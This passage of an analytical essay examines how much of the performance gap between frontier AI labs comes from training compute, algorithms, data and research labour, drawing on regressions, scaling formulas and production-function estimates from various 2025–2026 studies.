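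Gundlach and colleagues' own evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best score on a harder version of MMLU moved closer to the best score overall. But this mostly helps customers rather than less wealthy developers, since a very rich developer can also sell a cheap model. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

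### Which kinds of performance converge

Customers don't pay for low loss. But Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is central to understanding AI progress, because most other techniques harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. Even if that is right, a small difference in loss could mean a large difference in what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which accounts for few of the tokens in ordinary text but requires a model to learn general rules.

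Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a group that includes all three authors of the meek models paper, ask which measures of performance converge. They call a measure *P* meek if, for any growth rates *b* > *a* > 1 and any starting compute *C*₀:

*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

A measure is "meek" if the gap between two developers shrinks toward zero, and "mighty" if some gap remains forever. Any measure with an upper limit is provably meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure that has no upper limit and grows regularly is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. The boundary lies there because taking the logarithm of compute twice turns two different exponential growth rates into a constant difference.

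A model can look slightly better than another on one measure and far better on a different one. Suppose that one model makes a mistake on 1 percent of the steps in a task and another on 0.1 percent. On a test of single steps, they score 99 and 99.9 percent, which look almost the same. But if every step has to succeed, the first model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the second a task of 693. Because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, it can obscure gains that are clear in the length of task a model can finish, which has no upper limit. An engineer who checks the work every few steps may hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to leave the model alone for a day will.

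If errors fall in proportion to the loss above the floor, as Fogelson and colleagues assume in a simplified model, a lab with a lasting tenfold lead in compute makes about a third fewer errors than its rival and can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long. That ratio stays the same however far both labs scale up. The advantage is real but modest for ten times the compute. For jobs with a natural limit, it eventually stops mattering, as it has in chess, where a cheap smartphone can beat any human.

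Fogelson and colleagues set aside contests in which only rank counts, such as a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. If methods were equal, the firm with the most compute would keep winning those contests, even if only by a tiny margin. Diminishing returns would not help a rival catch up through more efficient pretraining, because a rival with a tenth of the compute would still need to make its pretraining ten times as efficient. But a narrow lead in pretraining loss is easier to overturn by improving something else. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab that is better at reinforcement learning could have the higher loss and still build the more capable model.

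## How much of the gap between rival labs comes from compute, algorithms or data?

Nobody outside the leading labs can say how much of the gap between Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's comes from compute, because neither company publishes the training compute of each model. Researchers have had to study larger, more mixed groups of models instead. In the most thorough statistical study, compute accounts for most of the progress at the frontier up to early 2025. Anthropic, however, attributes most of the progress in recent years to algorithms.

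### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, and many are variants that different people made from the same base model. Only 122 come from the ten developers the team classed as major.

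The team calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, then fitted this equation:

ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ *c* + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here *y* is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Log-odds suit exam scores because a model can't score above 100 percent, so gains in percentage points shrink near the top. β₀ is a constant, *c* is training compute, and β_c is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. The term δ_t is the same for every model released in period *t*, so it measures progress that all developers share. The term ν_j is the same for every model from developer *j*, and the team calls it the developer's "secret sauce". The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

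The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79. That would take a model from 50 percent to about 69, from 80 to about 90, or from 90 to about 95.

The other terms are easier to interpret as compute multipliers, which give the extra compute that would have raised the score by the same amount:

multiplier = 10^(term ÷ 0.789)

For models released from July 2024 to March 2025, the shared term is 0.692 higher than for those released before October 2023. This means that a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a similar model from the last. The term for the period in between is 0.702, so the whole gain had arrived by mid-2024. Labs may have stopped sharing their improvements after that, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the lack of further gain could be noise.

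The developer terms compare each major developer with small developers:

| Developer | Term | Standard error | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
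| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Nvidia and Microsoft look the most efficient by far, but neither has led the frontier. Both are known for small models, which can depend heavily on larger ones. For example, Nvidia made its Minitron 4B model by trimming a larger model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The compute formula doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model.

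The estimates for the companies nearest the frontier are very imprecise. Within two standard errors of the estimate for OpenAI's term, the multiplier could be anywhere from about a fifth to several hundred. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain. The regression gives good evidence that some developers use compute better than others, but it can't rank the companies that people most want to compare.

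The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer comes from the model-specific term. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold. Most differences between major developers are smaller than that, so the choice of model within a company matters at least as much as the choice of company.

### Shares of the variation

How much a variable explains in a regression depends on which other variables were added before it. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each variable's contribution over every possible order of adding the variables.

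Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in log-odds, while 47 percent is residual variation between individual models. The developer's identity explains 14 to 18 percent, depending on whether the sample includes small developers, and the release period explains only a few percent. Among the major developers alone, compute explains 45 percent.

These shares depend heavily on how widely compute varies in the sample. A model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, and compute should be expected to explain a lot over a range that wide. When the team narrowed the range by splitting the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half, the developer's share rose as high as 34 percent. Close rivals differ far less in compute than the full sample does, so the developer probably matters more among them than these shares suggest.

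The split also changed the estimated benefit of compute. Ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds among the smaller models but only 0.47 among the larger ones. With a gain of 0.47, a large model that scores 50 percent would reach about 61 percent with ten times the compute, rather than 69.

### Testing the frontier figures

The claim that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues added up the contributions of the terms in the equation for the best-scoring models in the first and last periods, then calculated compute's share of each total. That share was 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, from the first period, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from the last.

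They also break down the improvement between the two models, from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. By this estimate, compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's usual standards.

Below the frontier, the results are very different. The compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to that decline. If small developers are included, the decline is almost 8,000-fold.

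One reason to doubt the frontier percentages is that they depend on an arbitrary starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both 77 and 88 percent if compute's contribution is measured from about 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used. Measuring from 10^26 FLOP, closer to what a serious rival might have had, would reduce compute's share for GPT-4.5 to 55 percent.

The two models also don't represent the frontier well. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 25 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The outside estimate for GPT-4.5 of 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27) seems too high, because it is 190 times the estimate for GPT-4.

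A fairer comparison would start from GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and efficiency improved 7.5-fold in between. Compute's share of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, would then be:

log 10 ÷ (log 10 + log 7.5) = 53 percent

With the 190-fold estimate, compute's share would be 72 percent. Compute still has the largest share in both cases, but its lead is much smaller than the 88 percent figure suggests.

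Mertens and colleagues knew that the estimates for closed models were shaky, so they repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on them. DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2 percent, then replaced GPT-4.5 as the final model. Compute contributed 1.5 to the improvement over Llama 2 70B, shared progress 0.7, and the change of developer −0.3. The two scores imply a total gain of 1.8, so compute would again account for most of it. (The published table gives a total of 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of its parts, so it probably contains misprints.)

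The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 looks wrong too. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 37 billion out of 671 billion. The figure in the data, 10^25.8 FLOP, is what the formula gives with all 671 billion. With the 37 billion used per token, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times as much as Llama 2 70B. At the same slope, compute would then have contributed about 0.5 of the 1.8. That estimate is rough, because refitting the regression with corrected figures would also change the slope, but this check supports the main result much less than it seems to.

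The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data do not cover the compute they use while working through a problem. The team reports that compute explains less of the progress at the frontier when these models are included, but is still the largest factor. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so the omission matters more than it did in early 2025.

### Two rivals at one date

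The same regression can compare two models from the same period. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent and DeepSeek V3 scored 73.2 percent, a gap of 0.70 in log-odds. In the data, GPT-4.5 had 63 times as much compute, and applying the correction described above to both models barely changes that ratio.

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so GPT-4.5's extra compute should have put it ahead by 1.42, twice the actual gap. The developer terms add 0.52 in OpenAI's favour, and the model-specific terms subtract 1.25. DeepSeek V3 therefore made up for about half of its compute disadvantage because it was unusually efficient and GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient.

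The slope for large models, 0.47 for each tenfold increase in compute, instead predicts a gap of 0.84. That is close to the actual gap of 0.70 and leaves little for other factors to explain. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the result depends on a slope that is hard to estimate precisely from the data. Still, with either slope, DeepSeek would have needed much more compute or much better methods to catch up.

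### Anthropic's figures for 2026

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's December 2026 post, reports his view that algorithmic progress has been so fast in the past few years that it has dominated the growth in model capabilities. Most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one training run.

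Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN. But the statement covers only "most" Claude models. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so outsiders can't check how much compute its best models needed.

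Kaplan also published figures for pretraining loss and for AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
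| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so we can compare losses only within a company.

OpenAI's models show how much reinforcement learning added. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, and o3 scored 22 points higher with hardly any further improvement in loss. Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss.

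Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these gains did not come from better methods alone. But OpenAI apparently got a bigger improvement from a new way of training than from a large increase in pretraining. Mertens and colleagues could not have seen this because their sample includes GPT-4.5 but not o1.

Pretraining has also improved quickly since then. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much lower loss than the Sonnet models, and an internal model from November 2026 has a still lower loss of 0.225 and an AECI score of 186.3. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that improvement on capability measures did not speed up as much. Researchers have not agreed on why.

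### Can both accounts be true?

The growth rate of training compute explains most of the disagreement. In the data that Mertens and colleagues used, compute grew 5,000-fold while shared efficiency grew 7.5-fold, so compute accounts for 81 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Training compute increased only about fivefold from GPT-4 to a 2026 Claude model with 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improved threefold a year over those three and a half years, it grew 47-fold in total, and compute accounts for 29 percent of the combined gain. Both cases use the same method and assume a similar rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for the larger share in the second case mainly because Anthropic did not make its training runs much bigger.

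The two accounts also define algorithmic progress differently. Mertens and colleagues define shared progress as whatever raises the exam scores of ordinary models at a given amount of training compute. Kaplan includes reinforcement learning, and perhaps other improvements that an exam would miss. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis by Ho and Berg, estimated that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run.

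Mertens and colleagues expect developers without superior access to compute to fall behind. If Kaplan is right, however, a lab could keep up without ever doing a very large training run. It would still need a lot of chips, because AI research uses compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for that research. A lab that trains its final models with 10^26 FLOP may have used many times that amount working out how to train them.

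Anthropic has reasons to play down training compute. Its post was part of an argument with OpenAI over how to limit AI development, and several US laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold. I would still not discount the figures, because misstating them would be risky for a company about to sell shares. But the broader claim that algorithms have dominated is a judgement, and AI assistance with research, which METR studied at Anthropic, makes credit harder to assign.

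Neither account explains why one leading lab is ahead of another. On AECI, Claude Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 179.4 to 176.4. That small gap is uncertain because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the gap comes from compute and how much from methods without knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

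### Data against model design

Algorithmic progress covers both better data and better model designs. Patel and Han measured the two separately and found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly documented recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from 2025. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which contains pages from scrapes of the whole web that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model.

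The researchers trained small models on many combinations of training recipe and text. They compared the models' scores on ten tests because pretraining loss depends on the text and would have been a poor measure. Improvements to the recipe and to the text affected scores almost independently, and adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation.

If data also matter most at the frontier, two labs with equal chips and similar network designs could still produce very different models. Rivals would have trouble seeing why, because labs publish much less about their training data than about almost anything else. But the experiment used only public data and recipes, which every lab could copy, so it shows where the field's progress came from. Any advantage a lab gained from private data would be in addition to that shared progress.

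Patel and Han give several reasons why the result may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully selected text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on it many times works worse than using a larger, less selective collection. This matters more for frontier models because their developers train them on up to 100 times the Chinchilla recipe's amount of text per parameter, which makes them cheaper to run.

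They also think that the 3.7-fold figure understates the value of work on model design. Much of that work keeps training stable on enormous clusters or makes it practical to process long documents. Such improvements may save little compute in a small experiment, yet without them a lab could not use its chips at all. The experiment did not cover synthetic data, which labs now use widely, or any training after pretraining.

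### Algorithms that depend on scale

Dividing a gap into compute and algorithms also assumes that a better algorithm helps every lab by the same factor. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

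The researchers first removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the combined improvements produced only a 7.9-fold saving. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better data, the total saving at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

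The team then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains changed with scale. Most gains did not. A transformer without its post-2017 improvements got better with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one. The exception was the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, and to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

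This happens when two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose that the loss above the floor is *b* × *C*^−β for the old design and *a* × *C*^−α for the new one, where α is greater than β. The new design then needs less compute to match the old one by a factor of:

gain = (*b* ÷ *a*)^(1/α) × *C*^(1 − β/α)

*C* is the compute that the old design uses. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.08 (made-up values), the gain grows with *C*^0.2, so a thousand times the compute makes the gain from the same invention about four times as large.

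Gundlach's team extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla recipe for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes made up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

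The extrapolation is long, starting from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The data from Mertens and colleagues offer a weak test at larger scales. When they let the benefit of compute vary by period, it rose from 0.64 to 0.80 per tenfold increase in compute, as one would expect if newer methods worked better at scale, but the rise was not statistically significant.

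*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Suppose a small lab trains on 10^20 FLOP with the old design and a large lab trains on 10^25 with the new one. Giving the small lab the new design would barely help it, but if it first had the large lab's chips, the new design would make its training four times as efficient. The share of the gap that comes from algorithms therefore depends on which difference one removes first, however good the data about the labs are.

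Labs with many chips benefit most from inventions of this kind, but the inventions may favour large scale partly because of what researchers have been looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up compute at the time. If chips had been scarce, researchers might have put more effort into methods that work well with little compute.

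### The yearly rate of algorithmic progress

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves can show how much a lead in methods is worth between rivals. If efficiency grows by a factor *r* each year, a lab whose methods are *m* months ahead gets *r*^(*m*/12) times as much out of the same chips. The last column of the table gives the lead in methods that would make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

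| Basis of the estimate | Years | Gain per year | Lead that offsets a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data and recipes at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.88-fold | 44 months |
| Known inventions, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 37 months |
| Published language models | 2012–2023 | 2.83-fold | 27 months |
| Shared progress across 809 models | 2023–2025 | about 3.5-fold | 22 months |
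| Epoch AI's best guess | recent | 10-fold | 12 months |

The first row combines the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gains that Patel and Han found. The second comes from Gundlach's team and the third from Ho and colleagues. The fourth spreads the 7.5-fold gain from Mertens and colleagues over the 1.6 years between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those in the first two rows leave out reinforcement learning and anything labs keep secret, so they are probably too low for today's frontier. The estimate from Ho and colleagues may be too high for its own period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could cut the total gain by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's guess is the most relevant to current frontier models but also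 the most uncertain.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the choice of reference model. Gundlach's team imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year simply because they get bigger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

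Davidson suspects that companies get figures like tenfold a year by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. In another made-up example, last year's model used 10^25 FLOP and this year's uses 3 × 10^25, but the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the gain is a little over threefold. If the company instead tested its new methods on last year's budget of 10^25 FLOP, it might find a gain of only 2.5-fold. The second kind of figure is more useful for a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips, and by that measure the lab would need a longer lead in methods than the table suggests.

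## Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

A lab short of chips can try to catch up by finding better algorithms, but that takes chips too, because researchers have to train models to learn which ideas work. Whether good researchers can make up for missing compute depends on how much compute their experiments need and how far careful thought can replace experiments.

### The compute behind published algorithms

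In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. The list comes from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each technique, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and calculated the combined speed of the hardware.

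| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits rare words into common pieces | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | provides the basic network design | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
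| FlashAttention (2022) | speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

These are small amounts of compute. At the utilisation and price assumed earlier, one H100 would perform 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP in about 700 hours, at a cost of about $1,400.

Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers can check that the answers are still right without training a whole model. ZeRO needed a lot of hardware despite using almost no total computation, because a technique for coordinating many chips can only be tested on many chips.

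Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have blocked. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have blocked about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Both estimates overstate the effect, because researchers could have run smaller experiments or taken longer over them. Eight H100s cost about $140,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each, so a very small group could have afforded the chips for about half of the innovations.

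The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the total FLOP per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will require 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At today's assumed price, that is about $2.2 million of chip time.

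The true cost is higher, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers also pay for ideas that fail and for later trials at large scale. If, hypothetically, nine in ten ideas fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the $2.2 million becomes $22 million. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a small lab could not afford it dozens of times a year. The sample also leaves out reinforcement learning and anything the closed labs have not published.

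So a lab with few chips can make valuable discoveries, but we cannot tell from Barnett's data whether it can make them as quickly as a lab with many. Researchers who run only small experiments can also miss the value of algorithms that work best at large scale.

### A formula for research progress

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce something. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu apply one to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

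rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

*F* = (γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

*A* is the quality of the lab's current algorithms, and *F* is its research effort, which combines research compute *K* with labour *L*. The other symbols are constants:

- θ is overall productivity, which sets the scale.
- φ describes how past progress affects future progress. Below one, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Above one, it is easier.
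- λ is at most one and allows for wasted effort when many people work at once, for example because two teams try the same idea.
- γ is the weight on compute, and 1 − γ is the weight on labour.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can replace the other.

If σ is zero, compute and labour are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. If σ is exactly one, *F* equals *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form.

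σ matters a great deal for a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute. The table below weights compute and labour equally and measures both relative to the rival's.

| σ | Gain in research effort from ten times the labour, with compute fixed | Labour needed to match a rival with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | impossible |
| 0.8 | 2.7-fold | 414-fold |
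| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 2.5-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the research effort that a fixed stock of chips allows. If σ is 2.58, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could match the rival's research effort by employing two and a half times as many staff.

### Two estimates, two opposite answers

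Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what labs bought. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

ln(*K* ÷ *L*) = σ × ln(*w* ÷ *r*) + constant

Here *w* is pay and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and chip prices from cloud rental rates. Pay figures came from company accounts where they existed, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports.

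This baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That means when compute became half as expensive relative to staff, labs used about six times as much of it per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

The baseline ignores the size of frontier models. As those models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried an alternative that replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

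*E* = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

If a lab has twice as much research compute as training compute, it can run two experiments at full size. If it can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of that size, *x* is 1,000 and it can run 2,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and labour are close to perfect complements.

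The answers differ because they depend on whether compute is priced by the FLOP or by the experiment. Relative to pay, a FLOP became much cheaper, and labs bought far more FLOPs per employee, which looks like substituting compute for staff. But frontier models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Labs still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if staff could not replace experiments.

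Both models have problems. If the baseline were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. The frontier-experiments model makes more intuitive sense but depends more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much research compute each lab had, so they used a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending to assume it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data, and the estimate of σ comes entirely from changes in headcount.

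The one-third ratio also looks doubtful, at least if training compute means final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that those runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it probably changed a lot between 2014 and 2024.

Another objection is that the method infers how much a researcher contributes from what the lab pays them, and pay can differ from contribution. A lab may pay a star extra partly to keep them away from a rival, while someone who believes in the company's mission may accept less than they are worth to it. A gap between pay and productivity would affect the estimate of σ if it grew, but not if it stayed constant. The model also treats all staff as equally skilled, so it cannot be used to estimate what an exceptional researcher is worth.

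Compute also grew far faster than teams, so a regression on 27 observations can hardly separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed over the decade, such as investors' willingness to pay for larger models. The data contain no lab whose labour grew enormously while its compute stayed constant, which is the case that matters most for this question.

These estimates therefore leave the question almost entirely open. They also treat *x* as fixed, although raising it is one of the most useful things a good researcher can do. A lab needs far fewer chips for research if it can judge many design choices from tiny models, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's loss.

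### Ten times the compute or ten times the labour

People who need a number often use a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research progress = labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes that σ is one. Ten times the research compute multiplies the pace of progress by 10^0.45, or about 2.8. Ten times the labour multiplies it by 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

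A tenfold gap in compute is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. With equal labour, a lab with a tenth of its rival's research compute would progress at about 35 percent of the rival's pace. To keep up, it would need about 6.6 times as much labour (10^(0.45/0.55)).

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, explains, however, that labour here means how fast each researcher works, not how many there are. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares a fourfold increase to every technical employee working four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

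Hiring ten times as many researchers is much less effective than making each one ten times as fast, since ten people cannot do a day's work in a tenth of a day. Suppose that having ten times the staff is only as good as making everyone 3.2 times as fast (a made-up figure). Progress then rises 1.9-fold instead of 3.5-fold, and matching a rival with ten times the compute would take about 43 times the rival's staff. No lab could hire that many people, so it would have to find better ones, who choose more promising ideas or learn more from each experiment.

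The exponents are rough guesses, and if σ is below one, the formula overstates what labour can do. But it still shows that a large shortage of compute is hard to overcome, even when labour has slightly more weight.

### Chips that do research

So far, compute and labour have been separate inputs. To allow for chips that run AI researchers, Whitfill and Wu write total labour as:

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*_inf ÷ *c*

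*H* is the number of human researchers, *K*_inf is the compute used to run AI researchers, and *c* is the compute each AI researcher needs. *A* is the quality of the algorithms, as before, so better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 equally good AI researchers, its total labour is 2,000. Doubling the chips raises the total to 3,000 with no new hires.

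In Greenblatt's formula, compute becomes much more valuable if AI does almost all of the research, because a lab short of chips would then be short of researchers too. A lab with ten times the chips could have ten times the labour as well as ten times the experiments, and would progress 10^0.55 × 10^0.45 = 10 times as fast, compared with 2.8 times when only people supply the labour. The best division would give 55 percent of the chips to AI researchers and 45 percent to experiments. Tenfold is an upper limit, because extra chips mostly provide more AI workers, not faster ones.

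Labs have not reached that point, but they are moving towards it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, estimated from ratings by the company's own models that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Kwa estimated the gain in labour from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 level per person. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas form implies that they got 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much done. Kwa found that the result hardly changes for other plausible elasticities between coding and other work. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and people produce a lot of code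 they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. In Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.7 times as fast if compute stays the same.

AI labour has been a poor replacement for some kinds of talent. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had mainly sped up engineering work rather than research judgement, as Kwa notes. That judgement becomes more valuable as coding gets easier, because somebody has to decide which of many possible experiments to run on the available chips.

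### METR's assessment of Anthropic

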